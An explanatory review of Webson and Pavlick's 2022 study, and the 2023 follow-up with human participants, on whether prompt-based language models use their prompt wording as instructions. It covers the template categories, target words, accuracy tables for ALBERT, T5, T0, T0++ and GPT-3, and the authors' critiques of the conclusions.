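# Webson and Pavlick on whether prompt-based models understand their prompts

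## What did Webson and Pavlick set out to test?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to fill a gap or come next. To get it to do a task, people give it a prompt, which usually combines some wording about the task with the material to work on. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University tested whether that wording works as an instruction. They gave models correct instructions for a task, instructions for a different task, and unrelated sentences about zoning or soup stock, then compared how fast the models learned. The models often learned about equally fast. The paper first appeared in 2021, and the final version came out in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

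### From labelled examples to prompts

The task was natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In the first pair in the study's training set, the premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The premise does not entail the hypothesis, and nearly contradicts it, so the correct answer is no.

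Around 2020 the usual way to teach a model such a task was fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes this as adjusting a model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, on thousands or more labelled examples. Each label is an arbitrary code, such as 0 or 1, that nothing in the input explains. Webson and Pavlick compared this to showing a person the two Iraq sentences, asking for a 0 or a 1, and rewarding correct answers. The person would need a lot of trial and error to work out what earns the reward, but wouldn't have to guess at the task if asked whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct.

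A prompt turns each example into a question of that sort. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, split the job into two parts. A "pattern" $P$ puts fixed wording around the texts and leaves one word blank. A "verbalizer" $v$ assigns a word to each possible label. If $M(w \mid P(x))$ is the model's score for putting word $w$ in the blank, then the score for label $l$ on example $x$ is

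$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x))$$

and the label with the highest score wins. In the later study the fixed wording goes by the name of template, the assigned words are the target words, and a prompt is one template combined with one set of target words. With "yes" standing for entailment and "no" for its absence, a model gets the Iraq pair right if "no" scores higher than "yes".

### The hypothesis and the people who held it

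Prompts helped models learn tasks faster, and Webson and Pavlick set out to test whether this was because the models took the prompts as meaningful descriptions of the task, just as people learn a task faster once somebody explains it. They wrote that many researchers silently assumed this explanation and that three groups argued for it openly.

Schick and Schütze were one of the three, and they made the case with restaurant reviews. One review praises the best pizza the writer has ever had, a second mentions better sushi for half the price, and a third finds the pizza average and not worth the price. The first two have different labels. We can't tell from these examples alone which label the third should get, since the labels might separate pizza from sushi or comments on price from everything else. Once we know that the task is to spot remarks about prices, it's clear that the third gets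 the same label as the second. On MNLI, another NLI dataset, Schick and Schütze's method reached 74.7% accuracy from 100 labelled examples, against 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But their method also used unlabelled text and combined several models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the prompt.

Le Scao and Rush (2021) made a cleaner estimate in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, once with a prompt and once without, and divided the area between the two curves by the range of accuracy the curves shared. On almost every task, adding the prompt helped as much as adding hundreds of labelled examples.

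Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, took their inspiration from crowdworkers, who do new tasks by reading instructions. They trained a small model, BART, on 49 tasks and tested it on 12 others. Its score, which measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100, was 13 without instructions and 32 with them. Webson and Pavlick objected that these "instructions" contained worked examples as well as task descriptions, so the descriptions might have done little. But the breakdown by Mishra and colleagues suggests that the descriptions did help. On classification tasks, adding a written definition to a one-line prompt raised BART's score from 7 to 50, while adding worked examples raised it only to 14. Still, a definition may help partly by naming the permitted answers, and using those names requires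 much less than understanding the definition.

Brown and colleagues are the least certain of the group. They noted that people need only a brief instruction or a couple of examples to do a new language task, and they hoped for models with the same fluency. But they explicitly left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises a pattern from its training.

None of this evidence shows that a prompt helps because of what it means. A prompt also makes the input look more like ordinary text and replaces an arbitrary code with a familiar word such as "yes", either of which could help. Separating the effect of meaning from the effect of form required keeping the form roughly fixed while disrupting the meaning.

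### Five kinds of template

The study did this with more than 30 manually written templates in five categories. The table shows the Iraq pair in one template from each category, with "yes" and "no" as the target words.

| Category | Prompt text | A literal reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive: correctly describes NLI | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | "No", which is the correct NLI answer |
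| Misleading, moderate: a different task close to NLI | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are there lots of similar words in "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | "Yes", since all seven words of the hypothesis occur in the premise; wrong for NLI |
| Misleading, extreme: an unrelated task | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Is this a sports news? Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. | "No", which is right for NLI by luck |
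| Irrelevant: a sentence with no language task in it | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? | None, because the text sets no clear task |
| Null: no added wording | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. | None |

The "no" in the third row is correct by luck, so we can't conclude anything from a single pair, but such luck averages out over a whole dataset. Another extreme template asks, "Is this grammatically correct?" A literal reader would answer "yes" to every pair, because experts wrote the sentences and all of them are grammatical. Webson and Pavlick calculate that this reader would score 52.7% on NLI, barely better than chance. For the moderate templates, one of the two researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found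 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. Someone who strictly answered "Can that be paraphrased as...?" would therefore agree with the NLI label on 14 of the 30 pairs, which are the 13 without entailment and the one true paraphrase.

It is harder to say what a literal reader would do with the zoning sentence, but Webson and Pavlick (2022) expected people to do worse with it than with a proper instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) later spelled out the assumptions about human readers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and tested them on people. The assumptions were that people should perform better with instructive prompts than with misleading prompts, irrelevant prompts, or no instructions. In 2022, these were intuitions that Webson and Pavlick used as the standard for judging models. They regarded such gaps in performance as necessary but not sufficient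 for understanding, so they would count the absence of gaps in a model's performance as evidence against it.

To guard against cherry-picking, Webson and Pavlick wrote all the main templates before running the evaluation. They nearly always used the same order (premise, wording, hypothesis, answer) and tried to keep punctuation consistent, even giving irrelevant templates quotation and question marks that don't make sense there. But most of the moderate templates have quotation marks around the hypothesis and most of the extreme ones do not, so those two categories differ slightly in punctuation as well as meaning.

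Webson and Pavlick also varied the target words, using 13 pairs. These included "yes"/"no", near-equivalents such as "true"/"false" and "agree"/"disagree", arbitrary pairs such as "cat"/"dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" stands for entailment. The correct answer for the Iraq pair is therefore "no", "false", "dog" or "yes", depending on the target words. Combining templates with target words gives over 390 prompts, but Webson and Pavlick use only "yes" and "no" when they compare templates with each other.

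### Models, and why NLI

Some of the models had been through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term, along with a model called FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They reasoned that a model trained on enough tasks described in instructions would learn to follow descriptions of new tasks too. When they removed the instructions from the training data, performance on new tasks fell substantially, which partly supports the idea.

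The instruction-tuned models in the 2022 study were T0 and T0++, from Sanh, Webson and colleagues' *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). The same Webson was a joint first author of that paper, selected its training and evaluation datasets, and led the analysis of results. Webson was therefore helping to build instruction-tuned models while challenging the view that prompts work as instructions. In the T0 paper, Sanh, Webson and colleagues called that view the leading hypothesis, cited the early version of Webson and Pavlick's work as a challenge to it, and took no side.

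T0 is also the main reason for choosing NLI. Sanh and colleagues kept every NLI dataset out of its training, partly because people find the task intuitive without training. T0 was trained on paraphrase, sentiment and topic classification, which are close to what several of the misleading templates request. If T0 answered the NLI question anyway, it would be unlikely to be doing so because instruction tuning had taught it NLI. How new NLI was to T0 is open to some dispute. When Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on NLI, they also excluded paraphrase data because they judged the two tasks too similar. Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both.

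The full list of models runs from small to very large:

- ALBERT, with 235 million parameters (another word for weights), which fills in blanks and did best in preliminary trials of several small models.
- T5, in a version adapted to ordinary next-word prediction, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.
- T0, which is that same T5 after instruction tuning on 39 datasets, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.
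- T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned on 55 datasets.
- GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

Because T0 starts from T5, comparing the two at equal size shows what instruction tuning changes.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

The main dataset was Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), which merges four rounds of an annual entailment challenge. Its examples draw on news and Wikipedia. Trained annotators wrote or edited each hypothesis, according to *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a paper on a Turkish benchmark. The original data separated hypotheses that the text contradicts from those it merely fails to support. The merged version labels both "not entailment", so the task is yes-or-no.

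Webson and Pavlick tested the models on RTE zero-shot, with no labelled examples, and few-shot, with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them. Computing costs limited the tests of the 11-billion-parameter models to 0 and 16 examples. In the few-shot tests, ALBERT, T5, T0 and T0++ were fine-tuned on the examples, while GPT-3 was given them in its prompt, ahead of the question, with no change to its weights. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for the largest GPT-3, and the prompt could hold at most 16 RTE examples. GPT-3 also got a fresh set of examples for each test question, so it saw far more than 16 over a whole test. Because of these differences, its scores are not directly comparable with the other models' scores.

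When a model gets only a few examples, which ones it gets can matter a lot, so the study ran four random seeds, each starting at a different place in the training data. Within a seed, every template came with the same examples. Under seed 1, the four-example runs used examples 550 to 553 and the eight-example runs used examples 550 to 557. The study used only one seed for GPT-3 because of cost and usage quotas.

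Learning speed is the natural measure partly because the hypothesis is about speed. Fine-tuning with and without prompts also reaches similar accuracy after all 2,490 RTE training examples, so any benefit from good wording has to show up early. Labelled examples also give information about the task. Someone who reads "Is this a sports news?" and then sees 32 answers that make no sense for sports could eventually guess that the real task is something else. A misleading template should slow that reader down, even if it doesn't lead to failure.

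Scoring counted whichever of the two target words the model gave a higher probability as its answer. If a model gave "no" a probability of 3% and "yes" 2%, its answer counted as "no", even if a third word had a probability of 50%. With this method, researchers don't have to interpret free text, but the result can depend on capitalization. GPT-3 often ranked "yes" above "no" but "Yes" below "No" on the same example. A person reading the zoning sentence could also ask what the question is, but this scoring always records one of the two answers for a model.

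## Do models learn faster from good instructions than from bad ones?

Webson and Pavlick found that no model, given at least a few examples, did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. With 32 labelled examples, ALBERT did slightly better on RTE with a remark about zoning or soup stock between the two texts than with a correct instruction there. Most models did learn more slowly from misleading templates, though which kind of misleading template slowed them differed from model to model.

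### Accuracy by category

The table gives median accuracy on RTE in percent. Each median covers all the templates in a category and, except for GPT-3, all four random seeds. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%.

| Model and number of examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Misleading, moderate | Misleading, extreme | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
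| T0 3B, 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5 11B, 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| T0 11B, 16 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| T0++ 11B, 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

ALBERT and the T0 models did not do visibly better with a correct instruction than with an irrelevant sentence. The pattern also held on Adversarial NLI, a much harder dataset, where ALBERT's median after 1,024 examples was 55.6% with either kind of template.

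Webson and Pavlick acknowledged that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there is none, and argued instead from how small the gaps were. Some of the gaps are not that small. After 128 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5 had a median of 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones. That 5.3-point gap is large compared with the 7.8 points the model gained with instructive templates between 64 and 128 examples. But the gap between the means was only 3.0 points, and at 32 examples, when instructions would be expected to help more, the irrelevant templates were about a point ahead.

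GPT-3's gap of 4.3 points is also hard to interpret. With a single seed, the comparison rests on ten runs with instructive templates and five with irrelevant ones, so only a large difference would have been detectable. These figures don't show that GPT-3 benefited from correct instructions, but they are only weak evidence that it didn't.

Webson and Pavlick wrote that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one category of misleading template. Their significance tests support this for six of the eight models they tested with examples, but not for GPT-3 or the smallest T5. ALBERT, T5 3B and T0++ did worse with moderately misleading templates, T0 did worse with extremely misleading ones at both sizes, and T5 11B did worse with both kinds.

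ALBERT at first learned more slowly with moderately misleading templates than with instructive ones. It reached 65.2% after 32 examples with the misleading templates, less than the 67.0% it reached after 16 with the instructive ones. At that stage, it needed more than twice as many examples to do as well with misleading templates. By 128 examples, the gap had shrunk to one point. In the conference abstract, Webson and Pavlick wrote that models "can learn just as fast" with many bad prompts, but ALBERT's early results show that this does not always happen.

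### T0++ with no examples

Without labelled examples, every model except the instruction-tuned ones scored barely above chance, so only the results for T0 and T0++ are informative here. Webson and Pavlick list the zero-shot accuracy of each template, and averaging by category gives the following percentages.

| Model | Instructive | Misleading, moderate | Misleading, extreme | Irrelevant | Null |
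|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 3B | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| T0 11B | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| T0++ 11B | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 | 62.3 |

(T0 3B and T0++ have exactly the same two listed scores for null templates, which may be a copying error.)

The smallest model scored about the same with misleading instructions as with correct ones. T0++ scored 25 points higher with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, and it was the only model with a significant gap between instructive templates and every other category. Webson and Pavlick called this a positive result, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that a prompt's wording can work as an instruction.

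T0++ is the same size as the larger T0, so the improvement came from its additional training data. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, that data included the SuperGLUE benchmark except for its two NLI datasets. One of the included tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and several of the instructive templates closely resemble those questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with this type of question.

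Webson and Pavlick put more weight on individual templates that produced high scores when they shouldn't have. T0++ scored 78% with the prompt "Is this grammatically correct?", the same as with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying...?" It scored 72% with a remark that inflections are annoying and that it's good Middle English got rid of most of them. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing that well with such a prompt.

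But these templates are unusual. The grammar question was the best of the five extreme templates, and "Are we justified in saying" was the worst of the ten instructive ones. The Middle English remark was the best of the five irrelevant templates, and three of the others scored between 48% and 51%, about chance. Some results also suggest that models do follow their prompts. When asked "Is this French?", T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that a literal reader would score by answering "no" every time. T0++ may have answered the question it was asked, or it may just have tended to answer "no".

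The grammar case proves that a high score with a template is not evidence that the model followed it. A single counterexample is enough to prove this, but we need the averages to know how often models disregard their instructions.

Later work also suggests that a search can find irrelevant prompts that score well. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write prompts unrelated to a benchmark, filtered out any that contained task vocabulary, and kept revising the best performers. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the selected prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt. However, the model still saw each benchmark question, which stated the task. In the 2022 study, only the template could do so.

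### Target words and punctuation

Changing the target words had a much larger effect than changing the template. With ALBERT's best instructive template, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. With the same number of examples, ALBERT's best and worst template categories differed by less than 10 points.

Even replacing "yes"/"no" with near-synonyms such as "agree"/"disagree" made models learn more slowly, and the gap didn't close until they had seen 256 examples. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often made performance worse.

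Webson and Pavlick then used T0 3B to compare a bad template with good target words to a good template with arbitrary ones. One prompt used the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as target words. The other used a question about whether the hypothesis was true based on the passage, with "cat" for entailment and "dog" for its absence. T0 learned far faster with the first prompt. With many arbitrary pairs, models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples. For comparison, Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults, given no verbal instructions, reached 60% within 18 trials on an arbitrary mapping between quantities and shapes.

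Webson and Pavlick concluded that models are sensitive to what the target words mean, which they welcomed, but that this sensitivity overrides the meaning of the whole prompt. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because the cat/dog prompt doesn't specify which animal stands for which answer. A model could understand the question perfectly and still need examples to learn the code. A model that reads "Are we justified in saying...?" literally should also find it hard to answer "no" when the answer is yes, so slow learning with reversed answers isn't a sign of poor understanding. The cat/dog results do show that T0 was poor at learning a new code, which is a different weakness from misreading an instruction.

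The punctuation test is more relevant to the main result. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation and question marks from irrelevant and instructive templates, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 3B dropped substantially with the irrelevant templates but didn't change significantly with the instructive ones. T5 3B's accuracy stayed the same with irrelevant templates and rose with instructive ones at 32 and 64 examples.

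Whether ALBERT and T0 learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones depended on a few punctuation marks. With these marks, even an irrelevant template can be read as a question. For example, a premise and a stray remark about zoning, followed by the hypothesis in quotation marks and a question mark, can be read as asking whether the hypothesis is true. The Middle English template had these marks too, although Webson and Pavlick left them out when they quoted it in their discussion. They also found that ALBERT learned poorly from a null template made up of the hypothesis, a blank and the premise, but learned as fast as with instructions once they added the punctuation that Schick and Schütze had used.

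### What follows, and what else could explain it

Webson and Pavlick expected people to learn faster from good instructions than from bad ones, but the models they tested mostly did not. They therefore saw little evidence that prompts help models because models understand them as instructions, though they had not yet tested their expectation about people.

Accuracy measures understanding only indirectly, and Webson and Pavlick considered several ways a model might understand an instruction without its scores showing it. For example, the model might be unable to do NLI at all, like a person who fully understands a question but finds it too hard to answer. This is a real problem for the zero-shot results of models without instruction tuning, so the study concentrated on models that had seen some examples and scored clearly above chance.

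A subtler version is that models rely on superficial cues and never reason about entailment. For example, a model might answer "yes" whenever the two texts share most of their words. It would get the Iraq pair wrong but many others right, and it would do about equally well whichever template it was given. Webson and Pavlick replied with preliminary results on HANS, a test set Pavlick had helped build, in which such shortcuts often give the wrong answer. ALBERT, trained on a few RTE examples, did reasonably well on it, so they thought it unlikely that models relied on shortcuts alone.

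Other results make this reply look weak. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, another fill-in-the-blank model, on prompts with 16 MNLI examples per label. On HANS, the model scored 98.7% where the shortcut gives the right answer and 7.4% where the shortcut gives the wrong one. For example, it judged that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president". Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that the fine-tuning was largely responsible. With 512 examples per label, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose from 51.1% to 84.3%, while its accuracy on HANS fell from 62.6% to 54.8%. Neither team tested ALBERT or trained on RTE, so ALBERT may have been an exception, but few-shot fine-tuning can teach a model a shortcut that makes the instruction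 unnecessary.

Another possibility is a lack of compliance, meaning that models ignore the template. Webson and Pavlick answered that if models did this, results wouldn't differ between the categories, but they do. Shortcuts in the examples can't explain the differences either, because within each seed every template came with the same examples. Webson and Pavlick suggested that features of the prompt interact with features of the examples, and allowed that the meaning of a prompt might matter in this way even if models don't use it as people would. The differences show that models don't ignore the template completely, but a model might still ignore only the irrelevant sentence, which would be sensible.

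Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on varied prompts to make it robust to phrasing, and Webson and Pavlick judged the result "too robust". With 16 examples, moderately misleading templates lowered T5 11B's score by about 7 points but did not lower T0 11B's. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) later found that models could benefit from training on instructions with missing, misspelled or shuffled words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned only on damaged instructions scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.8% after tuning on intact ones. Most of each damaged instruction was still readable, so the model may have understood it well enough.

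### Labelled examples teach the task too

The labelled examples may teach the task whatever the template asks for, and this is the explanation that most threatens the few-shot results. If so, the comparison reveals very little about how a model treats its instructions. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, had already found that null prompts were often competitive with hand-written ones once a model was fine-tuned, and that wording was extremely important only without fine-tuning. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge search results and measured how much their scores varied between paraphrases of the instruction. Training reduced this variation by 54–71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect at 8 billion, where the variation was much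 smaller to begin with. The parallel is loose because Choi used thousands of examples and no misleading instructions.

The 2022 results contain better evidence. With no examples, T0++ averaged 82.4% with instructive templates and 57.7% with irrelevant ones. With 16, the averages were 83.2% and 82.1%, so a study that began at 16 examples would have missed the large initial gap. The examples raised the instructive average by less than one point and the irrelevant average by 24. A good instruction alone was therefore worth about as much as 16 labelled examples, as the hypothesis under test predicts.

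The way Webson and Pavlick chose their final models may also have hidden some differences between templates. They trained each fine-tuned model for up to 30 passes over its examples and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the validation set, the same set they reported scores on. The selection therefore used labels beyond the nominal 16 or 32. It's hard to know whether this narrowed the gaps between templates, but "16 examples" understates the help the models received.

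The study measured learning speed partly to address this objection. After four examples, T0 3B had the same median, 68.1%, with moderately misleading templates as with instructive ones. Its performance with the two kinds of template had also barely differed without examples, so the examples can't have erased an earlier difference. The few-shot results are therefore fair evidence against the smaller T0 but poor evidence against T0++. Webson and colleagues later argued that few-shot tests, though less controlled, are probably the better way to probe what a model can do, and that zero-shot results still count.

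Webson and Pavlick closed by warning users that prompts, because they make a model easy for anyone to use, could create "an illusion of instruction following" that is worse than having no instructions at all. The grammar question is an example. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that agrees with the NLI labels 78% of the time must have answered "no" for at least a quarter of the pairs. Someone using T0++ to check grammar would have received those answers as judgments about grammar, with nothing to indicate that the model was doing a different task.

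## How do people respond to the same prompts?

In 2022, Webson and Pavlick compared models with their own assumptions about how people would respond to prompts. In 2023, they joined Alyssa Loo and Qinan Yu, also at Brown, to give nearly the same prompts to several hundred people. The 2022 assumptions were that people would do better with instructive prompts than with misleading prompts (A1), irrelevant prompts (A2) or null prompts (A3). They concluded that A1 and A3 were right but A2 was wrong, because people did about as well with an irrelevant remark between the two texts as with a proper instruction.

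### Separating the two tasks

The 2023 team chose the examples for misleading prompts by hand so that NLI and the surface task (the one the prompt literally asks for) always have opposite answers. This was to rule out literal answers that are right for NLI by luck.

In one item, participants read a passage stating that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit is called a doe. They then answer the question "Are there lots of similar words between the above passage and the following sentence?" for the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". A person who compares words answers "yes", because every word of the sentence occurs in the passage, while a person doing NLI answers "no", because the passage contradicts the sentence. Assuming the person is competent at both tasks, a single answer shows which one they did.

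The team took 22 templates from the 2022 study and edited them lightly for human readers. Five were instructive, ten misleading, five irrelevant and two null. Each misleading template came with five examples and each of the others with twelve, for a total of 194 items. The team chose the easiest examples they could find, because they wanted to measure the effect of the instructions and not people's skill.

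The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person answered one test item, with no examples and no feedback, and then four control questions, two on a surface task and two on NLI. The controls came last so that they couldn't influence the answer to the test item. The team collected 597 responses and dropped 93 from people who finished all five questions in under 33 seconds, which left 504.

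Four instruction-tuned models answered the same test items. T0++ had never trained on NLI, while Flan-T5, a T5 model of the same size, had. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### What people and models did

The table gives the median NLI accuracy (%) across the templates in each category. In the misleading column, a low score means the reader followed the prompt.

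| | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.1 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 30.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| T0++ | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 50.0 |

People mostly followed misleading instructions, as A1 predicts. When the question was whether the two texts had the same meaning, everyone answered that question and scored 0% on NLI. On the same items, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% and the other two models scored 60%. But people took some misleading templates more literally than others, and their NLI scores ranged from 0% to 77% across the ten. Only about 15 people saw each one.

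Webson and colleagues concluded that T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tend to do NLI whatever the prompt asks. The scores for individual templates clearly support this only for Flan-T5, which gave the NLI answer on 38 of the 50 misleading items. T0++ gave it on 29 and GPT-3.5 on 26, close to the 25 expected from coin flips, so these two models didn't reliably follow the instructions or reliably do NLI. GPT-4 gave the NLI answer on 19 items, which is closer to how people responded, but its scores ranged from 0% on some templates to 100% on others.

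These scores are also hard to read as a choice between tasks, because for nearly every misleading template, all five examples had the same correct answer. The NLI answer to the same-meaning items was always "yes", so a model that tends to say "yes" to such a question would also score 100%. The human controls guard against this because their surface-task answers are the reverse of those in the test items, but the team reported controls only for people.

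People given irrelevant templates still did NLI. With the remark about Middle English inflections, they scored 79%, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Their median across all the irrelevant templates was only about two points below their median with proper instructions. With roughly 150 answers in each category, the study could have missed a real difference of several points, but A2, as Webson and Pavlick used it, requires a large difference.

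By this measure, the models seemed to depend more on good instructions than people did. Replacing instructive templates with irrelevant ones lowered the median by 12.5 points for T0++ and GPT-3.5, 21 for GPT-4 and 37.5 for Flan-T5. Applied strictly, the 2022 standard would imply that Flan-T5 understood its instructions best and that people hardly understood theirs.

The evidence for A3 is weaker than for the other two assumptions. People's median score was five points lower with null templates than with instructive ones. But there were only two null templates, and people scored 62% on one and 84% on the other. The gap is much clearer among the 186 people who answered all four controls correctly and took a normal amount of time. Their medians were 90.9% with instructive templates, 88.9% with irrelevant ones and 63.3% with null ones.

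Among people who passed the controls, the median NLI score with misleading templates was 0%. This is partly due to how they were selected. Anyone who had a misleading test item saw the same instruction again in the controls, so passing meant reading that instruction literally. Webson and Pavlick recognised this and kept everyone in the main results. Fewer than half of the 504 people answered both surface-task controls correctly, compared with about three quarters for both NLI controls. So some of the people who gave NLI answers to misleading prompts may have misread the question or done the surface task badly.

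### Which part of the 2022 argument survives

In the published abstract, Webson and colleagues withdrew the claim that high scores with irrelevant prompts are evidence that a model doesn't understand instructions. They still claimed that models' failure to follow misleading instructions is a cause for concern, and presented the new data as support.

The withdrawn claim was a large part of the original argument. The 2022 measurements behind it are still valid, but they no longer show a difference between models and people. The 2023 paper calls the models' tendency to do NLI after an irrelevant remark "likely more a feature than a bug".

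### When people get feedback

Most of the 2022 evidence came from models that had seen labelled examples, whereas the main human experiment gave people none. To see how examples affect people, the team ran a small pilot with undergraduates. Each student answered 32 items under one fixed instruction. After every item, eight students learned whether their answer was correct for NLI, regardless of what the instruction asked. The other five got no feedback.

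The student with the instructive prompt got a perfect score, and the students with the zoning remark did almost as well, with or without feedback. One of them wrote that the remark was confusing because it appeared in every question and didn't seem relevant.

Misleading instructions had less predictable effects. One student, given a paraphrase prompt and no feedback, judged paraphrases throughout and scored much lower on NLI. Another student, given the same prompt with feedback, noticed that the second sentence didn't need to cover all the details of the first and soon switched to NLI. With the grammar prompt, feedback confused one student, who ended up answering by gut reaction, while another worked out that the task was to judge whether the statement was true given the paragraph.

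Some students gradually began to treat the grammar question as NLI, even without feedback. They noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical, began to doubt the question, and interpreted it more broadly. One decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement based on the text". T0++ can't have reached its 78% on the grammar question this way, because without examples it processed each item separately.

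The pilot weakens A1 for the few-shot tests, because a model that abandons a misleading instruction after 16 NLI labels may be doing what a sensible person would do. Webson and colleagues wrote that instruction-tuned models seem to largely match people when both get examples, and to fall short when neither does. With only 13 students spread over five instructions, the pilot can show that people sometimes reinterpret an instruction, but not how often they do it or whether they need more examples than a model.

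### How far the human results reach

NLI was the only reference task, and people may default to it unusually easily. The team acknowledged this and argued that it strengthens the main result, because people followed misleading instructions even though they had a natural default. That is a good argument about A1, but it doesn't apply to A2. A2 might well be true of a hidden task like sorting news by topic, which a person who saw an article and a remark about soup stock would have had little reason to guess.

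Participants also read beforehand that each paragraph would contain a yes-or-no question. This gave them some help, because most of the irrelevant items contained only one possible question, the hypothesis in quotation marks followed by a question mark. It can't be the whole explanation, since people also scored 73% with null templates, which have no such marks, and the students' version of the zoning prompt had none either.

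Mechanical Turk workers may also have encountered NLI in earlier studies. In a separate pilot, the team compared 29 workers who reported no experience of language research with 67 from an earlier, unfiltered group. The newcomers followed instructions more closely, doing better at NLI when the prompt asked for it and much worse when it asked for something else. The team called the result inconclusive but predicted that a full study of newcomers would strengthen the finding on misleading prompts. Past experience could also have helped workers guess the hidden task behind an irrelevant remark, which would make A2 look more wrong than it is. The students' results are slight evidence against this possibility.

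### Testing people and models under comparable conditions

Researchers who measure how people respond, instead of assuming it, still have to decide what counts as the same test for a person and a model. Andrew Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, compares this to a problem in animal psychology, where an apparent difference between species may only reflect a difference in how researchers tested them. He likens giving a model a bare question to shouting one at a stranger in the street. A participant in a laboratory knows that the experimenter wants correct answers, but a model trained on the internet has learned to continue jokes and hasty forum posts as well as careful prose, and the question alone doesn't indicate which of these should follow.

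In the case study on grammar, a model reads "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" and must choose between "interrupts" and "interrupt". The verb's subject is "boy", so the singular is correct, but "boy" stands between two plural nouns. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences more reliably than models. But their human participants did 40 practice trials and got feedback after every trial, while the models got no instructions or examples.

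Lampinen put a few correct sentences in front of each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None of these sentences came from the hardest condition, which has a singular noun between two plurals. In that condition, the error rate of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 92% with no prompt to 19% with two sentences and 16% with eight. With two sentences, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the trained people in every condition.

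The prompt seems to work mainly by indicating that grammatical sentences are wanted, rather than by teaching the model the construction, because even eight sentences with no nesting brought Chinchilla's error rate in the hardest condition well below people's. Adding nested examples did help somewhat. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them after training. Only 55 people completed that experiment, so their early performance is uncertain. The comparison between people and models is still inexact, because the people read Italian and looked for errors, while the models read English and chose the next verb.

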